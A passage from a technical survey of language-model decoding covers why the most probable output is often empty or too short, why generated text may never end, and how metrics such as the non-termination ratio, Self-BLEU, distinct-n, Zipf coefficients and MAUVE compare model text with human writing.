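Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, trace short outputs to local normalisation, the requirement that the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1 at every step. The probabilities of all continuations of a partial text therefore add up to the probability of that partial text. If the model has given a bad beginning too much probability, later steps can only divide that probability among the continuations.

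In their example, a model translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word and has to choose between "a" and "an" before it generates the noun. It gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. "Helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird" are equally likely after "a", so each of those three translations has a probability of 0.2. Only "autogyro" can follow "an", so "an autogyro" has a probability of 0.4 and is the mode.

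The end token is the extreme case, because no later token can lower the text's probability. For a sentence about British rowers winning Olympic gold, the empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1. A complete translation could be more probable only if the log-probabilities of all its tokens added up to more than −10.1, but the correct translation's total had fallen below that by the third step. The empty output ranked 622nd at the first step, so a beam narrower than 622 would have discarded it.

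In Murray and Chiang's Russian–English system, widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 reduced the length ratio from 0.90 to 0.31 and BLEU from 24.9 to 3.7. With a beam of 1,000, 37.3% of outputs were empty. Adding a fixed bonus per word to the log-probability raised BLEU to 25.7, so most of the drop in this system came from outputs being too short.

Eikema and Aziz object to this diagnosis. The helicopter model fails because it must commit to an output before it has the whole input. A normal translation model has the entire source sentence at every step, so local normalisation does not limit which probabilities it can represent. Murray and Chiang acknowledge that their models have the whole sentence, but argue that a model can still assign too much probability to the beginning of an output. Local normalisation thus explains why overestimating the end token's probability does so much harm, but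 not why the model overestimates it.

### Label smoothing

Many developers train translation models with label smoothing to prevent overconfident predictions. The training target for the human-written token is then typically 0.9 instead of 1, and all the other tokens share the remaining 0.1. Shi and colleagues repeated the wide-beam test from the previous section on models trained without label smoothing.

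| Translation | Label smoothing | Empty rate | Log-probability of ending at once | Average per token of human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | no | 43.0% | −8.94 | −0.40 |
| German to English | yes | 52.5% | −9.41 | −0.51 |
| Japanese to Chinese | no | 2.0% | −12.78 | −0.61 |
| Japanese to Chinese | yes | 3.0% | −11.78 | −0.72 |

Without smoothing, a 20-token English translation scores about 20 × −0.40 = −8.0, higher than the empty output's −8.94. With smoothing, as in the previous section's example, the translation scores −10.2, lower than the empty output's −9.41. Smoothing reduces the length at which the empty output starts to score higher from about 22 tokens to about 18.

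In this model, smoothing made ending immediately slightly less probable, but it lowered the probability of full-length text by more. Smoothing is at most a contributing factor in empty outputs, since 43% of the German–English outputs were empty without it.

### One end token for every length

The network scores each token by combining its current hidden state with a list of numbers specific to that token, and the end token's list is the same at every position. Shi and colleagues argue that learning to end texts after 10, 20 or 50 tokens therefore also makes the model assign some probability to lengths that never occur in training, including zero. In the German–English model with smoothing, at the first position, the end token was nearly 4,000 times as probable as the least likely word, although no training translation ended there.

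More leakage should occur when the right length is hard to predict. Shi and colleagues measured this difficulty as the perplexity of the translation's length given the source sentence's length. A perplexity of 27.4 means the length is as uncertain as a choice among about 27 equally likely values. They also removed English–German training pairs with unusual lengths. None of these models used label smoothing.

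| Training data | Perplexity of length | Empty rate | Log-probability of ending at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, all pairs | 27.4 | 42.5% | −9.47 |
| English–German, commonest 75% of lengths | 12.4 | 20.0% | −11.43 |
| English–German, commonest 50% of lengths | 6.9 | 1.0% | −13.26 |
| Japanese–Chinese, all pairs | 12.0 | 2.0% | −12.77 |

Among the English–German models, the share of empty outputs falls sharply as length becomes more predictable. But the Japanese–Chinese model has far fewer empty outputs than the English–German model with almost the same length perplexity, so something else about the languages or the data also affects the rate.

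In the most direct test, researchers gave each output length its own end token, 512 in all, so a 12-token translation ended with a different token from a 13-token one. In the German–English model, the log-probability of ending immediately fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The researchers also exempted the new end tokens from label smoothing, but that can't explain most of the drop, because removing smoothing entirely had only reduced the share to 43%.

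With separate end tokens, the length ratio rose from 0.26 to 0.74, but the average output was still about a quarter too short.

### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

These explanations all point to errors in the model. Yoshida and colleagues argue that a model without any errors could still have a bad mode, because its training data contain noise. Suppose an input has $N$ good outputs, all equally probable, and $M$ bad ones, also equally probable. A share $\epsilon$ of the training examples is bad. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\epsilon/M$. The mode is bad when:

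$$\frac{\epsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\epsilon}{N}$$

Multiplying both sides by $MN$ gives $\epsilon N > M - \epsilon M$, and therefore:

$$\epsilon > \frac{M}{M+N}$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad outputs, the most probable output is bad only when more than a third of the training examples are bad. An abstract for a scientific paper might have 2^100 good versions, so with 10 bad outputs, a share of bad examples above 7.9 × 10^-30 is enough. If one training example in a trillion were bad, the most probable abstract would be bad, but a random draw from the model would be bad only once in a trillion tries.

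Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors, because there are few of them and so each gets a relatively large share of the probability. Examples include empty texts and copies of the input. Eikema and Aziz cite Ott and colleagues (2018), who found that copies in the training data made translation models copy more often as the beam widened.

If a model copies the source sentence once in a billion times, the copy has a log-probability of −20.7. At the German–English average of −0.51 per token, the copy would be more probable than any human translation longer than about 40 tokens. Correcting for length would not help, since the copy is about as long as a good translation.

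Random sampling has the opposite weakness. If a model is trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of a spelling error, a typical sample contains about ten errors, and only 1 in 38,000 has none. But the correct spelling is the most probable choice for every word, so the mode has no errors. Searching for the mode therefore protects against rare mistakes that take many different forms, but sampling works better against a few mistakes that recur in the same form.

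### Exact modes of larger models

Yoshida and colleagues found the exact modes of five models, including the three LLaMA models from the previous section.

| Model | Inputs with an empty mode | Typical probability of the empty output |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT, Chinese to English | 57.7% | varies with sentence length |
| GPT-2, last sentence of a story | 28.7% | 4 to 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
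| Alpaca | 16% | 0.18 in 10,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 0.025 in 10,000 |

The GPT-2 model gives the empty output a higher probability than LLaMA-7B does, but the empty output is less often its most probable one. GPT-2 has to add only one short sentence, which can be quite probable. When LLaMA-7B's most probable output was not empty, it was mostly a single short answer to a factual question. Both patterns fit the argument that the empty output is more likely to be the most probable one when a prompt has many good continuations.

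Yoshida and colleagues investigated the empty modes by searching for the most probable text of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the overall mode was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable 6-token translation was "Four people were killed." (−9.77), and the most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." (−9.60). The longer translation can be more probable, even though adding a token always lowers the probability of a partial text, because the probability of a complete text also includes the probability of stopping where it does.

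Nearly all of these translations were fluent and relevant once the length allowed a full sentence. For the GPT-2 story model, all 30 randomly selected fixed-length modes were grammatical and fitted the story. This is good evidence that short text can be both highly probable and of good quality. The results provide little evidence about loops, because 12 tokens leave hardly any room for one.

Even when the search excluded the empty output, 17.2% of LLaMA-7B's modes were the string `\end{code}`, according to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024).

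Exact search can't easily exclude every kind of bad output, so Yoshida and colleagues guided an ordinary beam search of LLaMA-7B with a classifier that predicted whether an answer would be good. Human raters preferred the guided answers in 55.0% of cases and the ordinary ones in 30.5%. However, the classifier learned from a model that scores answers for general quality, so some of the improvement may come from choosing better answers rather than removing degenerate ones.

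### When a task has only one right answer

If the number of good outputs matters, the problem should be smaller in tasks with few good outputs. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared translation with grammatical error correction, using the same type of network for both and no label smoothing. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped steeply. Grammar correction quality levelled off at a beam width of about 10 and did not get worse, and the most probable corrections were not too short.

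For grammar correction, the model gave the single best output an average probability of 40%. For translation, the 1,000 outputs of a very wide beam together rarely covered half the probability. The noise formula predicts this difference in the modes. With one good output and ten bad ones, noise would have to exceed 10/11, or about 91%, to make the mode bad.

Grammar correction and translation also differ in other ways, such as how much of the input the model can copy. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, changed only the amount of information in the input. They trained translation models on source sentences cut to between 0% and 100% of their length, in steps of 10%, but left the translations complete. More translations are possible when the model is given less of the source.

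Wide beams produced shorter outputs as the source shrank, while greedy decoding produced outputs that were much too long. Repetition also increased. Length errors therefore also occur outside translation. They may attract less attention in story writing because developers usually use sampling for stories, and a story has no single correct length.

The models' probabilities became more spread out as the source shrank. Label smoothing also spreads them out, but it had very little effect on length or repetition in these experiments, so a flatter distribution is not enough to cause the failures. The failures seem to depend on how the model distributes probability among good and bad texts.

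### Where noise cannot be the cause

In reply to Yoshida and colleagues, Eikema (2024) points out in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* that noise in the data can't explain empty outputs when the data contain no empty texts. Shi and colleagues had removed all pairs with an empty text from their data, but their models still preferred empty translations. Yoshida and colleagues themselves attribute the GPT-2 story model's empty modes to model error, because the stories it was trained on were clean. They suspect that some of GPT-2's earlier tendencies about when to end a text remained after the additional training.

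Eikema also doubts the hypothesis of Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) that human-like text contains an amount of information close to the entropy. The hypothesis does not obviously distinguish the empty output from human text either. In Shi and colleagues' German–English model with smoothing, the empty translation contains 9.4 units of information and a 20-token human translation about 10.2, so the two would look similar by this measure.

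Eikema argues that the most probable output can be bad because models have to generalise. Most contexts occur only once in the training data, so the network must treat different contexts as similar and learn from them together. For instance, "house" and "fence" can follow both "He repaired the old" and "She looked at the colourful", but "sky" fits only the second. If the network represents the two contexts alike, "sky" also gains some probability after "He repaired the old". Over a whole text, such errors take probability away from good outputs, so a bad one can become the most probable.

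The shared end token fits this account, since what the network learns about ending long texts carries over to the first position. Eikema offers the explanation as a hypothesis and leaves others to test whether networks merge contexts in this way.

### Is the mode the wrong target?

Model errors and noise can both make a model's most probable output, its mode, a bad one. Eikema and Aziz argue that judging a model by its mode is a more basic mistake. They trained translation models without label smoothing and drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence. These samples were roughly as long as human translations, while beam search usually produced shorter ones. Riley and Chiang likewise found only a slight length bias and no excess repetition in random samples.

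Empty outputs were rare among the samples. Depending on the language pair and the type of text, between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences had at least one empty output in 1,000 samples, and those sentences had only 1.2 empty outputs on average. For German and English news, all 1,000 samples together covered 7% to 9% of the total probability. Eikema and Aziz therefore consider the most probable output an essentially arbitrary choice among a huge number of outputs.

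They propose minimum Bayes risk decoding instead. It draws a set of samples and chooses the candidate that is, on average, most similar to the others:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y^{(s)}, h)$$

Here $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ are the samples, $h$ is a candidate, and $u$ measures how similar two texts are. An occasional empty sample does no harm because it resembles none of the others.

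*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) treats searching for the mode as a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which the utility $u$ is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise. Searching for the mode therefore counts a translation that differs by one word as no better than an empty one. This makes little sense for a sentence with thousands of good translations, though it may suit a question with a single correct answer.

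With 30 samples per sentence, the alternative did better than beam search for English to Nepali, scoring 34.9 against 31.3 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to a human translation. It did worse for English to German news, scoring 31.5 against 34.9. Beam search can do well even when the most probable output is bad, because a narrow beam usually doesn't find that output.

Even where the mode is good, finding it can be hard. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof uses a model that writes a random row of true-or-false values and stops if they satisfy a given logical formula. Otherwise, it adds another random token, which halves the text's probability. Finding the mode therefore reveals whether any row satisfies the formula, a problem that is itself NP-hard. Real models can be much easier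 to search, and Stahlberg and colleagues found the mode for every sentence in their tests.

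## Measuring text that does not end

A model can also have the opposite problem and never produce the end token. Testers can't generate an infinite text, so they set a limit far above the normal text length and count the outputs that reach it.

### The non-termination ratio

In their 2020 paper on consistency, Welleck and colleagues call the share of such outputs the non-termination ratio. For $N$ prompts and a limit of $L$ tokens, where $|y^{(n)}|$ is the length of the $n$th output, it is:

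$$r_L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[|y^{(n)}| \ge L\big]$$

The limit $L$ has to be far above normal length because a model that always stops still writes some long texts. Suppose the end token has a probability of 1% at every step of pure sampling. The texts average 100 tokens, and all eventually end. With $L$ = 100, 37% of them would count as non-terminating. With $L$ = 500 the share is 0.7%, and with $L$ = 1,000 it is about 1 in 23,000.

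Welleck and colleagues set $L$ to 1,500 for Wikipedia sentences that averaged 28 tokens. This was more than ten times the length of the longest training text. For GPT-2 they used 500, so that the test would fit in their graphics processor's memory. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) used 1,000 for GPT-2, which can't handle more than 1,024 tokens.

A ratio at a single limit can't distinguish texts that end late from texts that never end. Here are two invented models with 100 outputs each:

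| Outputs still unfinished at | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Model B | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The models look identical at 1,000 tokens, but almost all of model A's texts eventually end, while most of model B's unfinished texts probably never will. Choi and colleagues plotted such curves for small networks and concluded that a limit of about 100,000 tokens may be needed to tell the two patterns apart.

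No human text shows what length is normal for a model's written reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model with several others, including small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that never finished their reasoning on some prompts. Qwen publishes no recommended length limit for these models, so the evaluators set one at 32,000 tokens and called it arbitrary. It might be better to start from the lengths of the model's own correct responses and set the limit well above the longest.

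### Why average lengths mislead

Suppose nine of ten outputs end after 100 tokens and the other never ends. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the average length is 190. With a limit of 10,000, the same model's average is 1,090. Leaving out the output that never ends gives an average of 100 and hides the failure.

The median is 100 in all three cases. It doesn't depend on the limit as long as fewer than half of the outputs reach that limit, so a report can give the median together with the non-termination ratio.

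Statisticians call the tenth output right-censored, meaning its true length is unknown but is at least the limit. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats unfinished reasoning this way, and also treats the correctness of such responses as unknown, since the model might have found the answer with more tokens.

Even without a limit, the average length can be one that hardly any output has. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that the responses of Nemotron-4B, a small model, to hard problems fell into two groups. Some had fewer than 2,000 tokens, and 88% of those were correct. The others had between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, and only 0.6% of those were correct. An equal mix of 1,000-token and 17,000-token responses would average 9,000 tokens, which lies between the groups.

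### How decoding can make a text endless

Pure sampling always ends eventually if the end token's probability never falls below some fixed $\xi > 0$. The chance that a text is still running after $t$ steps is then at most $(1-\xi)^t$. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, meet this condition. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that many common kinds of model give infinite texts a total probability of zero.

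Welleck and colleagues call a decoding method consistent with such a model if the method also gives infinite texts zero probability. Pure sampling is consistent by definition. They proved that greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and top-p sampling each produce an infinite text with certainty from some models that give infinite texts zero probability.

The proof constructs a small network of this kind. Part of its hidden state is always positive. To score a token, the network multiplies this part by the token's weights, which are positive for every word and negative for the end token. The rest of the hidden state records which words have already occurred, and this can only raise the scores of words. The end token therefore ranks last at every step.

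The positive numbers never exceed 1, so the end token's score has a lower limit and its probability stays above a fixed positive value. Pure sampling will therefore eventually pick it. But the end token is always the least probable token, so a decoding method that discards even the single least probable token at each step can never pick it.

A model with two words shows the effect for all four methods. At every step, "tick" has a probability of 0.5, "tock" 0.4 and the end token 0.1. Greedy decoding writes "tick" forever, and top-k with $k$ = 2 and top-p with $p$ = 0.8 write an endless mixture of the two words. Beam search with width 2 doesn't stop either. At the second step, for instance, it keeps "tick tick" (0.25) and one of the two-word texts with a probability of 0.20, and drops the finished text "tick" (0.05).

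The most probable text under this model is the empty text, which has a probability of 0.1. Exact search would therefore return the empty text, while greedy decoding, which is meant to approximate exact search, would never stop.

The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that training produces them. The proof uses an untrained network whose weights were chosen to rank the end token last.

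### Measurements on older models

Welleck and colleagues therefore trained two kinds of recurrent network, a simple one and an LSTM, which retains information over longer stretches of text. They trained each kind ten times and gave every network about 10,000 prompts of ten tokens. The table also includes Choi and colleagues' results for the smallest GPT-2 model after further training on Wikipedia text.

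| Decoding method | Simple network, L = 1,500 | LSTM, L = 1,500 | GPT-2, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| Greedy decoding | 12.35% | 1.53% | 27% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 1.38% | 0.07% | 5% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 0.25% | 0% | 3% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% | 25% |
| Top-p, p = 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.02% | 14% |

In Welleck and colleagues' own test of GPT-2 with greedy decoding, 37.91% of texts reached 500 tokens. Their lower length limit may partly explain why this figure is higher than 27%.

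For GPT-2, top-p sampling was far worse than top-k. With $p$ = 0.2, top-p keeps only one token whenever the most probable one has a probability of at least 20%, so it often behaves like greedy decoding, while top-k with $k$ = 2 always keeps two tokens. Developers now usually recommend much higher values of $p$, so these results are weak evidence about top-p at current settings.

The ratio also varied between training runs. The LSTM's ratio of 1.53% has a standard deviation of 1.41 percentage points, so testing only one trained network could have found almost no endless texts or twice as many. The tokeniser also affected the ratio. With whole words instead of word pieces, the simple network's ratio under greedy decoding was 6.07%.

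In newer models, the problem seems to depend partly on size. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report*, larger Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models finish their reasoning much more reliably than the small ones. The report suggests this may be because the small models did not receive reinforcement learning on their own outputs, but it does not test that explanation.

### Two ways to guarantee an end

The simpler remedy is to always keep the end token as a candidate in top-k and top-p sampling. The token is then at least as likely as in pure sampling, so the same proof applies and every text eventually ends. With $p$ = 0.2, this reduced the LSTM's non-termination ratio from 0.13% to 0.01%. Welleck and colleagues attribute the remaining cases to the finite length limit.

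Text that eventually ends can still be very long. If the end token has a probability of one in a million at every step, the average text is a million tokens long. The change also has no effect on greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable candidate.

For greedy decoding and beam search, Welleck and colleagues proposed a self-terminating model, in which the end token's probability rises at every step:

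$$p_t(\text{end}) = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma_k$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at step $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The probability of the end token is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Once this lower bound exceeds one half, the end token must rank first, so greedy decoding stops. The table shows when that happens and how much the LSTM's performance drops.

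| $\varepsilon$ | Floor reaches one half after | Non-termination ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 tokens | 0% | 219.7 |
| 0.001 | 693 tokens | 0% | 186.0 |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 tokens | 0.18% | 183.6 |
| Ordinary LSTM | never | 1.48% | 178.2 |

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001, the guarantee takes effect only long after the 1,500-token limit, which is why some texts still reached it. (The paper gives the ordinary LSTM's ratio as 1.48% in this comparison and 1.53% in the earlier one.)

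For GPT-2, Welleck and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ = 0.0025, which forces greedy decoding to end within about 277 tokens. The non-termination ratio fell from 37.91% to zero, but perplexity rose from 20.92 to 27.25, so the typical probability of a token in human text fell by 23%. One reason is that the floor on the end token's probability applies even in the middle of a sentence, and by token 100 that floor is already 22%.

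Choi and colleagues point out that a good model's end probability has to be able to fall. If the training data contain both "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl", the best end probability after "boy" is one half, but after the comma it is zero. They kept the rising floor and let the network choose any probability above it:

$$p_t(\text{end}) = \sigma_t + (1-\sigma_t)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)$$

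With $\varepsilon$ = 0.00001, GPT-2's perplexity was 20.69, about the same as the ordinary model's 20.72. But 23% of greedy texts still reached 1,000 tokens, compared with 27% for the ordinary model, and this difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. The floor reaches one half only after about 69,000 tokens, far more than GPT-2 can handle. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.0005 lowered the share of texts reaching 1,000 tokens to 7% but raised perplexity to 21.63. Within the lengths that GPT-2 can write, preventing endless texts therefore still raised perplexity, though by less than before.

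### Loops and texts that are merely long

An output that reaches the limit may be stuck in a loop or may just need more room. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) found both cases in R1-Distill-14B and QwQ-32B. In the part of the output meant for the final answer, these models were sometimes still reasoning at the limit and sometimes repeating "Wait, let me continue". A test should therefore check whether the answer ends as well as whether the reasoning does.

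To separate the two kinds, a tester can apply a loop rule to the last part of every output that has no end token. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) describes a quick way to do this for reasoning that is still unfinished at 32,000 tokens. Software takes the last 64 characters and finds their nearest earlier occurrence. If a text ends with many copies of "He looked out at the sea.", the match is 26 characters back, which is the length of the sentence and the space after it. The software then checks that the repetition is long enough to count as a loop.

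The tester can let the remaining outputs continue to a higher limit and read those that still don't end. Reading is necessary because rules that detect only exact copies miss some repetition. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 wrote repeatedly that a baseball player had gone on the disabled list, but usually with a new date, so the text might be classed as long rather than repetitive.

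The share of unfinished responses that loop can differ greatly between tasks. With default settings and a limit of 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B left its reasoning unfinished in about 136 of 360 responses to the structured prompts of Chen and Wang. 59 responses looped to the limit, so at least 77 of the unfinished ones were long but not looping. On the tasks with known answers (section on test settings), nearly all of the unfinished responses were long but not looping, so a higher limit might have let most of them finish.

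The loop rate can't replace the count of outputs that reach the limit either, because some loops end by themselves. When Chen and Wang added a penalty on frequent tokens to Llama-3.1-8B's default settings, the number of texts with a loop rose from 58 to 85 out of 360, but the number that looped until the limit fell from 54 to 7.

A non-termination ratio above zero, which Welleck and colleagues interpret as evidence that decoding is inconsistent, can also occur when every text would eventually end. In Chen and Wang's test without truncation (section on why loops continue), the end token was always a candidate, so every text would eventually have ended. Yet at a temperature of 0.6, loops alone gave non-termination ratios of about 15% for Qwen3-4B and 11% for Llama-3.1-8B. A tester can check whether decoding has made an ending impossible or only improbable by recording, at each step, whether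 the end token is still a candidate and how probable it is.

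## Comparing a set of texts with human writing: variety statistics and overall scores

A model could pass every test described so far and still write nearly the same story for every prompt. Most of the earlier measures score one text at a time, so they can't detect this. Testers therefore also calculate statistics for a set of the model's texts and compare them with the same statistics for a set of human texts.

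### Five statistics for a whole set

The simplest statistic is unique tokens, the number of different tokens in the set. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the set divided by the total number of n-grams. It resembles 1 − seq-rep-n, but it pools all the texts, so a phrase that occurs once in each of two texts counts as repeated.

Self-BLEU scores each generated text with BLEU, a translation metric based on shared word sequences, using the other texts as references, and averages the results. A high value means that the texts resemble one another. The set-level compression ratio is the size of all the texts joined together divided by their compressed size.

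The table gives these statistics for three invented sets of two texts each. The varied set contains "the cat sat down" and "a dog ran home". The looping set contains "the cat the cat" and "a dog a dog". The identical set contains "the cat sat down" twice. The compression ratios come from the simplified compressor in the section on loops.

| Statistic | Varied | Looping | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
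| Unique tokens | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Distinct-1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Compression ratio | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Self-BLEU | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average seq-rep-2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Repetition within a text and similarity between texts both affect distinct-2 and the compression ratio, so neither metric distinguishes a model that loops from one that always writes the same thing. Self-BLEU measures only similarity between texts, and seq-rep-2 measures only repetition within a text, so reporting both separates the two faults.

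Self-BLEU is slow to compute. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports that scoring 1,000 texts against 4,999 others took about seven hours on one processor core. Papers also calculate Self-BLEU in different ways. *MAUVE* uses all the other texts as references at once, while *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares texts in pairs. The human news texts in the 2024 paper scored at most 0.003, compared with 0.31 for the human web texts of Holtzman and colleagues, so values from the two methods are not comparable.

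The fifth statistic, the Zipf coefficient, describes how quickly word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest. Software plots the logarithm of each word's frequency against the logarithm of its frequency rank and fits a straight line. The coefficient is the steepness of that line. If a set contains only four distinct words, which occur 12, 6, 4 and 3 times, each frequency is 12 divided by the word's rank, so the coefficient is exactly 1. If all four words are equally common, it is 0.

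### A human-like Zipf coefficient in looping text

In Holtzman and colleagues' 2019 test of GPT-2, human text had a Zipf coefficient of 0.93, beam search 0.94 and top-p sampling 0.95. Beam search was therefore closer to human text on this statistic, even though more than a quarter of its texts ended in a loop and top-p texts hardly ever did.

The coefficient depends only on how often each word occurs, so shuffling the words in the set would leave it unchanged. A loop can also leave it unchanged. If a model wrote every text in the tiny set ten times over, the four words would occur 120, 60, 40 and 30 times. The line would move up, but its slope would still be 1.

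A single slope also captures little of the whole curve's shape. When Holtzman and colleagues plotted n-gram frequency against rank, the curve for beam search differed clearly from the curve for human text. Self-BLEU also differed, at 0.44 for beam search and 0.31 for human text.

### How length changes the statistics

As texts get longer, the number of unique tokens rises but distinct-n falls because common words keep recurring. Psychologists met this problem decades ago when they used the same ratio to assess children's language and found that children who said more scored lower.

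Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, confirmed that distinct-1 falls with length even when the underlying word probabilities stay the same. They proposed dividing the number of unique tokens, $N$, by the number expected if every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ were equally likely. For a set with $C$ tokens in total, the expectation-adjusted score is:

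$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Suppose a program draws tokens with equal probability from a vocabulary of 30,522. A set of 1,000 tokens contains about 984 different ones, so distinct-1 is 0.98. A set of 100,000 tokens contains about 29,400, so distinct-1 is 0.29. The adjusted score is about 1 for both.

In a test of ten dialogue systems, two had the same distinct-1 score, 2.35 on the paper's scale, although one wrote longer replies. That system had the higher adjusted score (5.23 against 4.80), and human raters also judged its replies more varied. Across all ten systems, replacing distinct-1 with the adjusted score raised the rank correlation with human ratings of variety from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another.

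Real words are not equally likely, so the correction is only approximate. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* calls the adjusted score length-independent, but Liu and colleagues found that it still fell as length increased on Twitter posts. They recommend checking how the score behaves on the training data before using it.

The compression ratio also rises with length. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full news articles had a ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles had 2.37. Cutting both to the same length removed the difference. Length also changed which model had the highest ratio. StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the highest ratio, 2.72, compared with 2.54 for Llama 2. After the researchers cut every summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article, Llama 2 had the highest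 ratio, 2.96, compared with 2.39 for StableLM.

Self-BLEU was only weakly related to text length in that study. But it depends on the number of texts when each text is scored against all the others as references, because each additional reference gives a text more chances to match.

Cutting texts to a common length can remove loops, which often come at the end. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) keeps texts whole and compares each one with others of the same length. It groups 800,000 generated stories by word count and divides each group into ten bands by variety score. A new story's band then shows how varied it is for its length. Because the comparison stories came from two language models, the bands don't show how a story compares with human writing.

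### Distance from the human value

For most of these statistics, the best value is the human one. Pillutla and colleagues' main tables therefore give the distance between the model's value and the human value for each statistic $T$:

$$|T(\text{model}) - T(\text{human})|$$

A table of distances is easier to read because 0 is best for every statistic. The values below are for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, continuing web texts up to 1,024 tokens. The perplexities come from GPT-2 Large, and the share of repetitive texts uses the rule of two copies at the end.

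| Statistic | Human | Greedy decoding | Pure sampling | Top-p, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.6 | 1.3 | 31.9 | 14.1 |
| Zipf coefficient | 0.952 | 0.975 | 0.930 | 0.966 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.382 | 0.417 | 0.360 | 0.413 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.878 | 0.115 | 0.913 | 0.868 |
| Repetitive texts | 0.2% | 85.9% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The Zipf distance is 0.02 for both greedy decoding and pure sampling, although greedy decoding looped in most texts and pure sampling in almost none. The Self-BLEU distance is about 0.03 for both greedy decoding and top-p. Distinct-4 clearly separates greedy decoding from the other methods.

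A distance from human writing also doesn't show whether the texts are too similar to one another or too varied. Greedy texts are more alike than human texts, while texts from pure sampling are less alike, and the two faults need opposite changes.

The choice of scale also affects which method appears closer to human writing. Greedy decoding has a perplexity distance of 11.3, compared with 19.3 for pure sampling. On a logarithmic scale, however, pure sampling is closer, because its perplexity is 2.5 times the human value, while that of greedy decoding is only about a tenth of it. A report should therefore give the original values next to the distances.

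### How MAUVE works

MAUVE, the measure that Pillutla and colleagues introduced, combines many differences between model text and human text in one score. The calculation has five steps:

1. Collect a set of human texts and a set of model texts, 5,000 of each in the original experiments.
2. Run every text through a language model, normally GPT-2 Large, and keep its hidden state at the last token. This list of numbers is the text's embedding.
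3. Pool all the embeddings and sort them into clusters of similar ones, 500 by default.
4. Calculate the share of human texts and the share of model texts in each cluster. This gives two histograms, $P$ for human text and $Q$ for the model.
5. Compare both histograms with mixtures of the two, plot the results as a curve, and measure the area under it.

The comparison in step 5 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

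$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{R_j}$$

It is 0 if the histograms are equal and grows when $P$ has many texts in clusters where $R$ has few. Comparing $P$ directly with $Q$ would give infinity if even one cluster contained human texts but no model texts. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each with a mixture $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. Each value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives one point on the curve:

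$$\left(e^{-5\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)},\; e^{-5\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda)}\right)$$

The first coordinate falls when the model writes texts that people rarely write, and the second falls when people write texts that the model rarely writes. The factor of 5 only spreads the scores over a convenient range.

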